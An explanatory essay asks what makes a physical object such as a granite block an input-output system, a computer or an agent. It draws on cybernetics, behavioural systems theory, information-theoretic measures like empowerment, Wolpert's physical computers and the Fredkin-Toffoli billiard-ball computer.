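# Inputs, outputs and computation in physical objects: rocks, billiard-ball computers and agents

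## What separates a rock from a computer or an agent

Rocks and computers are both physical objects that obey the same laws of physics and change from one state to another over time. Yet most people say that a computer calculates and a rock does not. Hardly anyone thinks that a rock is an agent, meaning something that chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Researchers in several fields have tried to explain these differences. Philosophers of computation study what it takes for a physical thing to carry out a calculation, philosophers of action study what it takes to act, and researchers in the younger field of agent foundations look for a mathematical account of what an agent is.

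A rock has states, follows physical laws and interacts with its surroundings, so none of these obvious criteria separates it from a computer or an agent. It can be warm or cold, here or there, still or vibrating. It takes in heat in the sun and gives it off at night. If someone kicks it, it moves, and it pushes back on the foot exactly as hard as the foot pushes on it.

*What's the difference between a computer and a rock?* (Helwer, 2022) is a dialogue in which one speaker proposes the usual definitions of a computer and a second objects to each. Defining a computer as an artefact that people use to speed up calculation excludes animal brains and the cell that assembles a protein from a string of DNA. Requiring it to work by electric charge excludes computers that people have built out of marbles, water and pulleys. Requiring it to carry out a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model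 of computation, excludes every physical object, because a Turing machine needs an endless tape and no physical object has endless memory. The revised definition requires the object's physical states to match the states of some finite machine, and the laws of nature to carry each state to its proper successor, in cases that never came up as well as in those that did. Rocks still meet this definition, because some finite machines have only one state. The first speaker wants to exclude such machines as useless but cannot find a general rule for doing so.

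Helwer also put the question to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who called it "one of those meaningless distinctions, like the difference between alive and not-alive". The comparison is more helpful than the dismissal, because biologists work without an agreed definition of life by asking narrower questions, such as whether something grows or reproduces. The puzzle about the rock can also be divided into narrower questions, and much of the confusion comes from answering one and assuming the others are settled.

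### Three questions about one block

Someone can tap one face of a granite block with a hammer and listen at the opposite face. The block is about as simple as a physical object gets, and people can ask every question about it that they ask about rocks, computers and agents.

Roughly, an input is something set from outside that affects what the object does, and an output is something the object determines that the outside can respond to. Tapping a rock affects the sound at its far face, so there is a fair case that the rock has both inputs and outputs.

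To judge whether a rock computes, we can compare it with devices like the half adder in *Pondering computation in the real world*, a small circuit with toggles and lights. A person flips the toggles to set two binary digits, and the lights show their sum. The same post describes a machine that adds using marbles, which the user drops in at chosen places at the top. Both devices have inputs and outputs, but so does a crowbar. Few people would say that a crowbar computes, though someone could argue that it multiplies a force by a fixed ratio, and that would be hard to refute.

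The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from the general idea of an agent as a being with the capacity to act. The standard view in philosophy explains action through intention, and intention through the agent's mental states. The entry adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency, so the standard view may be too demanding. The half adder has clear inputs and adds them correctly, but it is not an agent on either view, so computing is not enough for agency. Having inputs and outputs also doesn't seem to be enough for computing.

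### States, rules and what comes from outside

To get further than "roughly", one needs a way to describe rocks and computers in the same terms. The usual one is the dynamical system: a set of possible states together with a rule that gives the next state from the present one. If *x* is the state now and *x*′ the state one step later, the rule is a function *F* with *x*′ = *F*(*x*). (In continuous time, a differential equation does the same work.)

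Finding the right states takes some effort, even for simple objects. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, an early textbook on control in machines and animals, Ashby (1956) treats a system as a list of variables that an experimenter picks, and uses a pendulum as an example. If the list contains only the angle, no rule can give the next angle, because a pendulum five degrees off the vertical may be swinging up or down. Adding the mass of the bob does not help, but adding the angular velocity does, because the angle and angular velocity together determine what comes next. The list leaves out the pendulum's other properties, such as its colour and chemistry. Ashby acknowledges that people make this choice: "It is we who decide, ultimately, what we will accept as 'machine-like'".

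Given a sensible list of variables, a rock is a dynamical system too, so being one doesn't separate a computer or an agent from a rock. The cognitive scientist Beer makes a similar point about cognitive science in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, where he says that the mathematical idea alone is too weak to serve as a scientific theory of anything.

A more useful division is between closed and open systems. In a closed system, the next state depends only on the present state, as in *x*′ = *F*(*x*). In an open system, it also depends on something outside, so the rule has a second argument, as in *x*′ = *F*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the outside contribution at that step. Physicists often use "open" and "closed" to describe the flow of energy or matter instead. A pocket calculator constantly draws current from its battery, but the keys, not the current, determine which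 digits appear. Ashby separates the two senses by defining cybernetics as the study of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". Whether a system has inputs depends on whether differences outside it lead to differences inside it.

Ashby illustrates an open system with a machine that has a lever. The machine has four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the lever has three positions, each with its own rule for the next state. Suppose the machine starts in *c*. With the lever in position 1, it goes to *d*, then to *b*, and then alternates between those two. In position 2, it alternates between *c* and *d*. In position 3, it loops through *d*, *b* and *c*. Ashby calls the lever setting a parameter, and the parameter is the machine's input. He warns the reader not to confuse two meanings of "change": the machine's move from one state to the next, which follows the current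 rule, and a move of the lever by someone else, which replaces that rule.

### A machine with two states

Ashby's machine is a finite automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states and a table of transitions. It is abstract because the table doesn't specify a material, so brass, silicon or granite might carry it out. Philosophers call this "implementation", and defining it is the hard part. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system, including a rock, implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs.

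The smallest interesting automaton of this kind has two states and no inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, a reply to Putnam, uses it as the running example:

| State now | Next state |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | A |

Start it in A and it runs A, B, A, B for ever. The table leaves no room for anything else to happen.

Inputs and outputs lengthen the table. In Chalmers's definition, an automaton of the fuller sort has a set of states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs, and a rule that takes each pair of input and state to a next state and an output. Here is one with the same two states, where the input at each step is 0 or 1:

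| State now | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A | 0 |
| A | 1 | B | 1 |
| B | 0 | B | 1 |
| B | 1 | A | 0 |

An input of 1 flips the state and an input of 0 leaves it alone. If the machine starts in state A and receives 1, 0, 1, 1, it goes through states B, B, A, B and outputs 1, 1, 0, 1. The output is 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. The machine therefore computes a function that engineers use to catch errors in transmitted data.

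If the input is always 1, the longer table reduces to the shorter one, and the machine alternates between A and B. If the input is always 0, the machine stays in its starting state, which is how most people imagine a rock. A machine with inputs differs from one without them only when the input can vary. Over ten steps from A, the machine without inputs has one possible history, whereas the machine with inputs has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, one for each string of ten inputs.

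Chalmers's argument relies heavily on this branching. The states of an automaton without inputs form a single line that ends in a loop, or at most a few such lines, a structure Chalmers calls trivial. With inputs, the next state depends on both the current state and the input, so one state can have several successors. Chalmers says a wind-up toy could in principle go through the same sequence of states as a person, but would not be a cognitive system because it could follow only that sequence. If that is right, even a complete record of what an object did cannot establish what kind of object it is, because one also needs to know what it would have done under other inputs. A recording of one tap on the block and one sound therefore proves very little, since the listener has to know how the sound changes with the tap.

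### One system in two halves

So far, we have treated the outside only as a source of 0s and 1s. Most work on agents treats it as a second system with its own states and rule, where each system's outputs are the other's inputs. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) splits the state of a dynamical system into two parts, the environment and the policy. Altair chooses the word "policy" to leave open what kind of thing is acting, reserves "agent" for something with a particular inner structure, and asks whether behaving like an agent implies having that structure.

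Write *e* for the state of the environment and *m* for the state of the policy (*m* as in memory). One round then goes like this:

1. The environment's state determines an observation: *o* = obs(*e*).
2. The policy receives the observation and moves to a new state: *m*′ = *g*(*m*, *o*).
3. The policy's new state determines an action: *a* = act(*m*′).
4. The environment receives the action and moves to a new state: *e*′ = *f*(*e*, *a*).

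The next round then begins from *e*′ and *m*′. The policy gets only the observation, not the whole state of the environment, and the environment gets only the action.

A crude thermostat is an example of this loop. The environment is a room that is either cold or warm, and the policy is a switch that is either off or on. The observation is the room's temperature. The switch turns on when the observation is "cold" and off when it is "warm". One round of heating warms the room, and one round without heating cools it. If the room starts cold with the switch off, the switch turns on and the room becomes warm. In the next round, the switch turns off and the room becomes cold again. The room and switch therefore alternate between (cold, off) and (warm, on).

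The room and the switch together are the two-state machine without inputs. Each is an open system with an input and an output when described separately, but the pair is a closed system with no inputs. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, similarly treats agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems, and holds that what the agent does generally results from the interaction between them.

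Altair remarks in passing that the setting is symmetrical between the two sides. If we swap the labels in the thermostat example, the room becomes the policy. Its "observation" is the heat that arrives, its "action" is the temperature it presents to the switch, and the equations keep the same form. Later in the post, Altair breaks the symmetry by adding a performance score, but defines it over the states of the environment, so it applies to whichever half we have already labelled the environment. We can't tell from the loop alone which half might be an agent, or whether either is.

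It also assumes that, before step 1, someone has decided which variables belong to the policy, which belong to the environment, and which few pass between them as observations and actions. Altair describes this setting as a simplification and names textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning that share it, along with control theory, where engineers call the two parts the controller and the plant. The assumption does no harm for a designed device, because the designer chose where to divide the two parts and wired them together.

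### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what the assumption leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every candidate in his head and rule them out one by one. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, the other character, is inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no screen or controller, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

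They call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and model them formally with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the best expected reward. AIXI exchanges actions, observations and rewards with its environment over fixed channels. AIXI is not computable, though the environments it considers are, so agent and world are different kinds of thing even in the mathematics. An embedded agent like Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same kinds of parts as her surroundings, can reason about and alter herself, and lacks well-defined input and output channels.

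One of Demski and Garrabrant's examples shows how an agent's input and output channels can fail to be well defined. The world is bigger than the agent, Emmy, so it may contain a copy of her with the same program and experiences. When she decides to turn left, both turn left. Whether her output is one movement or two depends on where one draws the boundary around "her", although the physics is the same either way.

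The other example concerns the word "would", on which Chalmers's account of automata also leans. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. To compare the options it works out what it would get from each, and a common method is to take the probability of an outcome *B* given an action *A*:

*P*(*B* | *A*) = *P*(*B* and *A*) / *P*(*A*)

If an agent knows its own workings well enough to predict its choice, it gives probability zero to any action it will not take, and the formula gives 0/0 for that action. Alexei avoids this because he is outside the function and can consider giving it a different button press as input. Emmy's action is part of the world she is reasoning about, so to suppose a different action she must suppose a different world, and nobody has specified how that world would differ.

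This second difficulty arises only for an agent that reasons about itself, so it does not apply to a rock. The difficulty of drawing boundaries is more general. It arises for any object that exchanges influences with its surroundings on every side, as the tapped granite block does. The hammer strikes one face, but vibrations also come up through the bench, heat comes in from the experimenter's hand, and sound leaves through all six faces. The experimenter treats one of these routes as the input and another as the output, but nothing in the granite determines which routes these are.

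## What makes part of a physical object an input or an output

The usual description of the granite block treats the hammer blow on one face as the input and the sound at the opposite face as the output. We can define "input" and "output" in at least four ways, using free variables, intervention, information, or a way of sorting the possible histories of the world. All four allow the usual description, but some also allow stranger ones.

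### Variables that the laws leave free

Physical laws relate quantities to each other without marking any of them as an input. Ohm's law, *V* = *RI*, links the voltage *V* across a resistor to the current *I* through it, and it holds whichever of the two someone adjusts. The control theorist Jan Willems built a general theory of systems, the behavioural approach, on this observation. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, he starts from everything that could conceivably happen, which for a resistor means every pair of a voltage and a current. Ohm's law rules out most of these pairs, and Willems calls the remaining set the system's "behavior". For a 100-ohm resistor, this set includes 5 volts with 0.05 amps but not 5 volts with 1 amp.

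For a system that changes over time, the members of this set are whole histories. Willems (1987), in *Paradigms and Puzzles in Modelling Dynamical Systems*, defines an input this way: "The crucial property of the input is that it is a free variable." A variable is free if, whatever values someone picks for it over time, the laws allow a history with those values.

The survey *Behavioral Systems Theory* (Zerz, 2008) defines input and output exactly for systems with linear equations. The input is a set of as many variables as can be free together. The output is the remaining variables, none of which is free once the input is fixed. The number of outputs equals the number of independent equations.

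The resistor has two variables and one equation, so it has one input and one output. Either voltage or current can be the input, because every value of one has a corresponding value of the other. They can't both be inputs, because choosing one fixes the other. Zerz points out that the system determines the number of inputs, but there may be several valid choices of which variables they are. If the resistance falls to zero, there is only one valid choice, because Ohm's law becomes *V* = 0 and only the current can be chosen freely.

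The same ambiguity appears in larger machines. In the lecture *The Behavioral Approach to Systems and Control*, Willems (2003) asks whether the input at a car's steering wheel is the torque or the angle, and whether the input at the pedal is the force or the position. Variables at a point of contact typically come in pairs like these. In *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis*, Hughes and Branford (2021) treat the product of such a pair, such as voltage times current, as the power going into the system. We can't determine which variable is the input from the power alone, because the product is the same in either order.

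The struck face of the block has a pair of this kind, the hammer's force and the face's movement. To see what the definition makes of them, we can model the block crudely as two halves, each of mass *m*, joined by a spring of stiffness *k*. Let *F* be the hammer's force on the near half, and let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the displacements of the near and far halves. Nothing touches the far half except the spring. Newton's second law then gives two equations, in which two dashes stand for acceleration:

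*m* *x*₁″ = *F* − *k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*m* *x*₂″ = *k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The block has three variables and two equations, so it has one input, and *F* is the natural choice. Given the starting positions and velocities, any sequence of blows determines how both halves move. Hughes and Branford say more generally that an earlier state and the input since then determine the present state, and that the present state and input determine the output.

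However, the movement of the far half, *x*₂, also qualifies as the input. The second equation gives *x*₁ in terms of *x*₂, and putting the result into the first gives

*F* = 2*m* *x*₂″ + (*m*²/*k*) *x*₂⁗

where four dashes mean differentiating four times. Every smooth movement of the far half therefore has exactly one sequence of blows to go with it. By the free-variable definition, the sound can be the input and the hammer blow the output.

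Engineers have a test that excludes this choice. They call a choice of inputs "proper" if the outputs do not depend on derivatives of the inputs. With *x*₂ as the input, the output *F* depends on the fourth derivative of *x*₂, so a tiny but very fast wobble in *x*₂ would require an enormous force. According to Zerz, every linear system of this kind has at least one proper choice. For the two-part block, the only proper choice is the hammer's force, which most people would also choose. For the resistor, voltage and current are both proper choices, so the test doesn't always determine which quantity is the input.

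If the block floats in deep space where nothing can act on it, *F* is always zero. That leaves two variables and two equations, so there is no input. The halves may still vibrate against each other, but their starting positions and velocities determine all of their motion. Zerz calls a system with no free variables "autonomous" and gives an equivalent test, which is whether variables that have all been zero throughout the past must stay zero. The block passes this test because it never starts vibrating if it has always been still.

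As with Ashby's pendulum, whether an object has an input also depends on the laws and variables used to describe it. Willems (2000), in *Modelling dynamical systems using manifest and latent variables*, describes planets by Kepler's laws, which specify the possible orbits. The only variable is the planet's position, and its present position and velocity determine its later positions, so no variable is free. He also considers Newton's second law for a point mass, which relates its position to the force on it. A planet described this way has a free variable, the force, because the law alone doesn't determine it.

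Constant influences do not add inputs. *From Time Series to Affine Systems* (2025) applies the same definition, in which an input is a "maximally free" set of variables, to linear systems with a fixed offset. The block's weight is such an offset, because it affects the block but never varies. The weight cancels out when we subtract one possible history of the block from another, and the paper proves that the valid choices of input and output are the same for these differences as for the original system.

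Willems also distrusted inputs as a starting point because joining two physical objects often doesn't connect an output of one to an input of the other, as the usual diagram assumes. His 2003 lecture describes two water tanks, each with pressures as its inputs and flows as its outputs. When a pipe joins the tanks, the pressures at the join become equal and the flows become opposite, so one tank's input is set equal to the other tank's input. Willems says that such connections are the rule in mechanics, fluids and heat transfer. When a hammer hits granite, for example, the two share a position and push on each other with the same force. The loop between policy and environment, where each side's output is the other's input, therefore fits signals in a wire better than it fits the hammer and the granite.

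### Setting a variable from outside

Describing the block with the sound as its input seems wrong because nobody can cause a hammer blow by producing the sound. The intervention definition builds on this by defining an input as a variable that something outside the system can set, and an output as a variable that responds. Philosophers who analyse causes in terms of what someone could manipulate call their view interventionism.

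Setting a variable is different from watching it take a value. Whoever sets a variable overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone. A common notation for this is *P*(*Y* | do(*U* = *u*)), the probability of *Y* when someone sets *U* to the value *u*. *U* is an input to *Y* if at least two settings, *u* and *u*′, make a difference:

*P*(*Y* | do(*U* = *u*)) ≠ *P*(*Y* | do(*U* = *u*′))

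The hammer blow passes this test, since a harder blow makes a louder sound. To set the movement of the far face, someone would have to grip and shake it. That adds a force to the far half, so the second equation no longer holds as written, and neither does the formula that gave *F* from *x*₂. The near face would shake too, but no hammer blow would land on it. So in this arrangement the blow is an input to the sound, but not the reverse.

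The experimenter's arrangement, rather than the granite, determines which face is the input and which is the output. If the experimenter moves the hammer to the far face and the microphone to the near one, the input and output change places. Hughes and Branford discuss "reciprocal" systems, in which the effect of one terminal on another is the same in both directions, apart from a possible change of sign. Circuits made only of resistors, capacitors, inductors and transformers are reciprocal, and so are ordinary elastic solids. The same blow to the far face would therefore produce the same movement at the near face.

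The same equation can describe two situations in which cause and effect run in opposite directions. Willems takes the equation that relates the temperature along a metal bar to the heat supplied to it. If an electric heater supplies the heat, it makes sense to call the heat an input. But if the bar is radiating heat away, its temperature determines the heat flow, so treating the heat flow as the cause would be backwards. Willems concludes that the basic description should not include inputs and outputs. An interventionist could accept the equation and still say that the two cases differ, because someone can turn the heater up without first changing the bar's temperature, whereas the radiation depends on that temperature.

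Intervention also helps identify inputs in systems that run in a loop. Willems (1998) notes in *Open Dynamical Systems and their Control* that in control engineering, some mechanism usually selects the input based on the output. The thermostat's switch does this. Heat is a free variable for the room alone, as temperature is for the switch alone, but neither is free once the two are connected. Someone can test whether the heating is still an input to the room by disconnecting the switch, working the heater by hand and seeing whether the temperature responds.

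This definition has two problems. First, it requires a position outside the object from which to intervene. The universe as a whole has no outside, and Emmy had no such position when she reasoned about her own choices. Second, people can set almost any variable if they are willing to damage something. Someone with a soldering iron could force a calculator's display to show a 7, but we don't normally count the inside of the display among the calculator's inputs. The definition therefore needs a list of permitted interventions. We can learn from a calculator's manual that we should press the keys, but a piece of granite comes with no such instructions.

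### How many bits a tap carries

The intervention definition depends only on whether a tap changes the sound. Information theory also measures how much information the sound carries about the tap.

Suppose the experimenter gives each tap one of two strengths, hard or soft. A microphone at the far face reports "hard" if the sound is above some threshold and "soft" otherwise. Because of background noise, the report is wrong 1 percent of the time, whichever kind of tap it was, and each error is independent of the others. Call the tap *X* and the report *Y*. The mutual information between them is

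*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the report, measured in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the tap. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that anyone can get by changing how often each kind of tap occurs.

If hard and soft taps are equally common, so are the two reports, and *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit, the most it can be with two possibilities. Someone who knows the tap is still unsure whether this is one of the 1 percent of cases where the report is wrong. That uncertainty is

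*H*(0.01) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits

so the capacity is 1 − *H*(0.01), or about 0.92 bits per tap. It is lower than 0.99 because the listener doesn't know which reports are wrong, and a message needs some redundancy to make up for that.

If the error rate were 50 percent, the report would be no better than a coin toss and the capacity would be zero. If it were 100 percent, the capacity would be a full bit, because the listener could reverse every report. Capacity depends only on how well the listener can tell the signals apart, not on what they mean.

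The capacity also differs from the amount of information a particular experimenter sends. If only one tap in ten is hard, the reports carry about 0.41 bits each. If every tap is hard, they carry no information, although the granite is the same in each case. The capacity of 0.92 bits also depends on the hammer, the microphone and the threshold, so it is not a property of the granite alone. An experimenter with a better microphone could use four strengths of tap and send up to 2 bits with each tap.

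### Influence in both directions

Mutual information is symmetrical, so it doesn't show whether the taps affect the sounds or the other way round. "Directed information", which James Massey introduced in 1990, uses the order of events to separate the two directions. For a sequence of taps *X*₁, *X*₂, … and reports *Y*₁, *Y*₂, …, it adds up what the taps so far reveal about each new report, beyond what the earlier reports already revealed:

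*I*(*X* → *Y*) = Σ *I*(*X*₁, …, *X*ᵢ ; *Y*ᵢ | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ᵢ₋₁)

A similar sum gives the information that goes from earlier reports to later taps. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the amounts in the two directions always add up to the total mutual information. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) builds on this conservation law.

An example with two taps shows this. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose the strength of the first tap, then makes the second tap match the first report. If the first report is "hard", the second tap is hard. The first tap sends 0.92 bits to the first report. The second tap sends no further information to the reports, because the first report already determines it. The first report sends 0.08 bits to the second tap, because the experimenter copies the microphone's occasional errors, which can't be predicted from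 the first tap. The total is 0.92 + 0.08 = 1 bit.

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, applies the idea of capacity to an agent. It is the largest mutual information that an agent can create between a sequence of its own actions, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, and the observation that follows them, *O*ₙ:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ ; *O*ₙ)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes. If the experimenter is the agent, with taps as actions and reports as observations, the experimenter's empowerment for a single tap is exactly the channel's capacity, 0.92 bits. It is still 0.92 bits for ten taps, because the formula includes only the last observation and the block falls silent between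 taps. A later version by Capdepuy uses directed information and includes every observation, which gives about 9.2 bits for ten taps.

Plasticity is the converse of empowerment and measures how much an agent's observations can influence its actions. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If we treat the block and its microphone as the agent, the taps are its observations and the reports are its actions. If the experimenter makes full use of the channel, the same 0.92 bits are both the experimenter's empowerment and the block's plasticity. Abel and colleagues also show that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, because the two must share the information exchanged between agent and environment.

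They also speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has both non-zero plasticity and non-zero empowerment. It is plausible that an agent needs both, since a system that nothing can influence, or that can influence nothing, is a poor candidate for an agent. But if having both is enough, the block oddly counts as an agent. When the experimenter copies the reports, 0.08 bits go from the block and microphone to the next tap. If we apply the directed version of empowerment to the block, which has only one way of responding, this is its empowerment. It is non-zero only because the microphone makes errors. With a perfect microphone, the first tap would determine the first report, so the block would contribute nothing of its own and its empowerment would be zero.

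If we called the block an agent to a very small degree, the word would cover almost any noisy object that someone reacts to, such as a rattling window that makes a person get up and close it. Abel and colleagues do define an agent broadly, as any rule that gives probabilities of actions for each history of observations. Like Altair, they treat the two sides symmetrically and take the signals that pass between them as given. With their measures, we can calculate how much passes through a channel once someone has identified it, but finding the channel in an unlabelled object is a separate problem.

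### Sorting the possible histories of the world

All three approaches so far begin with variables of a particular object. Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* (2000), instead begins with the set of all possible histories of the universe, each of which specifies the state of everything at every time. A partition sorts these histories into groups so that every history is in exactly one group. An input is a group in one such partition, and an output is a group in another.

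The input partition divides the histories in which an experimenter taps the block at noon into those with a hard tap and those with a soft tap. The output partition divides the same histories by whether the microphone reports "hard" or "soft" a second later. Wolpert's outputs also include the question the device is answering, because an answer like "yes" means nothing by itself. Here the question is "Was the tap at noon hard?"

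Wolpert defines a physical computer as an input partition together with an output partition of this kind. Each partition normally needs at least two groups, and every group must contain at least one possible history. The tapped block therefore counts as a physical computer. So does a pairing in which the input is whether it rains in Lisbon at noon and the output is the microphone's report, because the definition doesn't require any connection between the two. The definition also doesn't specify which physical object is the computer, and Wolpert notes that one could choose the entire universe.

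Answering a question reliably is a separate requirement. Some input to the computer must guarantee the right answer in every history with that input. With a 1 percent error rate, the block fails this requirement because the report is "soft" in some histories with a hard tap. Wolpert also wants to prevent the partitions from performing the computation in place of the computer, so he considers a second computer that people can ask any yes-or-no question about the first one's output, with no further processing in between.

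The definition is so broad because Wolpert wants to prove limits on every possible computer. One of his proofs starts by supposing that each of two computers can take every yes-or-no question about the other's output. If the second computer has *k* possible outputs, there are 2ᵏ such questions about it, one for each way of assigning "yes" or "no" to the outputs. The first computer therefore needs at least 2ᵏ possible outputs, because its output includes the question. By the same reasoning, the second needs at least 2 to the power 2ᵏ. That is more than the *k* it has, so at least one of the computers cannot take every question about the other. The proof doesn't depend on speed, memory or materials, and a definition tied to a particular sort of device would have made it less general.

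Wolpert also has a counterpart to Willems's free variables. He calls two computers "distinguishable" if every combination of their inputs occurs in some possible history. Two blocks with separate hammers are distinguishable, because one can receive a hard tap while the other receives a soft one. The blocks would not be distinguishable if a single mechanical arm always struck both equally hard.

### Where the definitions disagree

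The two blocks with a single arm are a good test of all four definitions. Suppose each block has its own microphone with a 1 percent error rate. The two reports nearly always match, and their mutual information is about 0.86 bits. The test is whether each definition counts one block's sound as an input to the other's.

If we ignore the errors, the free-variable definition lets us call one sound the input and the other the output, since the first can take any value the arm can produce and the second is then fixed. Wolpert's definition also allows this, because we can sort histories by one report and then by the other. The intervention definition does not, because muffling the first block changes its sound but not the second block's. For the same reason, the capacity from one sound to the other is zero, despite the 0.86 bits. Capacity measures how much a sender could communicate by choosing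 the signals, so it assumes that a sender can set them. In that sense, it is a quantitative version of the intervention definition.

The definitions also differ on whether the starting state is an input. Suppose someone warms a rock and then seals it in a perfect flask, so that nothing can affect it and its temperature stays the same. On Willems's approach, the sealed rock has no input, because he treats its starting temperature as an initial condition and not as a free variable. Wolpert treats a device's starting state as the standard example of an input. Under the intervention and information definitions, the answer depends on whether the description begins before or after the sealing. If it begins before, the person who warms the rock is sending a message to whoever opens the flask. The difference matters for computing because people often load a computer's data at the start and then leave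 the machine alone.

Every definition allows the tap on an ordinary block to count as an input and the sound as an output. A garden wall, a taut rope or a puddle would also qualify, since each can carry a difference from one place to another. If having such a channel were enough to make something a computer or an agent, nearly every solid object would be both.

In the ordinary sense of the word, an agent's output must also depend on what that output will bring about. The block's sound depends on the tap but not on what the sound will bring about, so it is the same whether a loud sound leads the experimenter to stop or to hit the block harder. We could not tell this from either the 0.92 bits or the 0.08 bits.

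Computing requires more than an input and an output. *Physical Computing* (Dehghani and Caterina, 2023) sets out the conditions that Horsman and colleagues proposed for a physical computer. It needs a theory of how the device works, a way to encode abstract data into its physical state and decode the result, and at least one physical operation that turns inputs into outputs. Together, these must make the decoded result match the abstract calculation. For the block, the theory is the physics of elastic solids, and the operation is the passage of the vibration. But the block has no encoding until someone decides what a hard tap and a loud sound stand for, and with a suitable choice it can even be treated as a logic gate.

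## The billiard-ball computer

Two people with hammers can use a granite block as a logic gate. A tap stands for 1 and no tap for 0, and a microphone at the far face is set to output 1 only if the sound is louder than a single tap could make. The output is 1 if both people tap at once and 0 otherwise, which is the logical function AND. When the output is 0, the listener can't tell whether the first person tapped, the second did, or nobody did. The atoms of the granite move slightly differently in these three cases, but the differences soon turn into heat and nobody can recover them.

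Ordinary computers discard information in much the same way. *Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982) describes an imaginary computer that discards none. Its only moving parts are identical hard balls, which bounce off each other and off fixed mirrors.

### Why AND loses information

An AND gate takes two binary digits, *a* and *b*, and gives one digit, *ab*. If *a* and *b* are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, together they carry 2 bits of information. The result is 1 only a quarter of the time, so it carries

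−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.5 + 0.311 = 0.811 bits

and the gate loses the other 1.189 bits.

As far as physicists know, however, the laws that govern individual particles always take distinct earlier states to distinct later states, so anyone who knew the present state exactly could work out the past. In Scientific American, the IBM physicists Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer write that information is destroyed when two distinct situations become indistinguishable, and that this never happens in a system without friction. An AND gate is therefore a description of a large number of particles, most of which nobody tracks, and the missing 1.189 bits are somewhere among them.

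According to Landauer's principle, as Bennett states it in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, erasing a bit must increase the entropy of something else, either in the rest of the machine or in its surroundings. This produces at least *kT* ln 2 of heat per bit, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Computers in 1982 gave off between a hundred million and a trillion times as much, but Fredkin and Toffoli expected engineers to reach this limit eventually. Heat also restricts a computer's shape. The heat a machine produces grows with its volume, but it can only escape through the surface, so designers have to spread the parts out flat.

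Fredkin and Toffoli built their circuits only from gates that could exist in a frictionless world. Each gate had to be reversible and had to output as many 1s as it received, just as energy is conserved in a physical system. Neither condition implies the other. A NOT gate is reversible but changes the number of 1s. A gate that turned both 01 and 10 into 01 would preserve the number of 1s, but its input could not be recovered from its output. They also did not allow a wire to branch and carry the same signal to two places, as it can in an ordinary circuit diagram, because copying a signal requires its own physical process.

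### Balls on a grid

The computer is a flat surface with an imaginary square grid whose lines are one unit apart. Every ball has a radius of 1/√2 and moves along a grid line at one unit per time step. Its centre starts on a grid point, so it is on a grid point at every whole-numbered time. Someone reading the machine looks only at those times and takes a ball at a given point as 1 and no ball as 0.

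With this radius, two balls touch when their centres are √2 apart, which is the distance between diagonal neighbours on the grid. If two balls approach the same crossing at right angles and would reach it at the same time, they therefore touch one step earlier, when both centres are on grid points. The balls have equal mass and collide elastically, losing no energy to heat, so each leaves in the direction the other was going.

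For example, suppose one ball starts at the point (0, 2) and moves right, while another starts at (2, 0) and moves up. At time 1 they are at (1, 2) and (2, 1), where they collide. The first ball now moves up and the second moves right, so at time 4 they are at (1, 5) and (5, 1). Without the second ball, the first would have gone straight on to (4, 2). Without the first, the second would have reached (2, 4). Let *p* be 1 if there is a ball at (0, 2) at the start, and let *q* be 1 if there is a ball at (2, 0). The table shows which points have a ball at time 4:

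| *p* | *q* | Points with a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 1 | (2, 4) |
| 1 | 0 | (4, 2) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 5) and (5, 1) |

A ball at (1, 5) or (5, 1) therefore means "*p* and *q*", a ball at (2, 4) means "not-*p* and *q*", and a ball at (4, 2) means "*p* and not-*q*".

Fredkin and Toffoli call this the interaction gate. It computes AND, but it loses no information, because each of the four starting patterns leads to a different final pattern. It also keeps the number of balls the same. (Someone who read a ball as 0 and a gap as 1 would get a different function from the same collision, and researchers have since made gates like this with live crabs instead of balls.)

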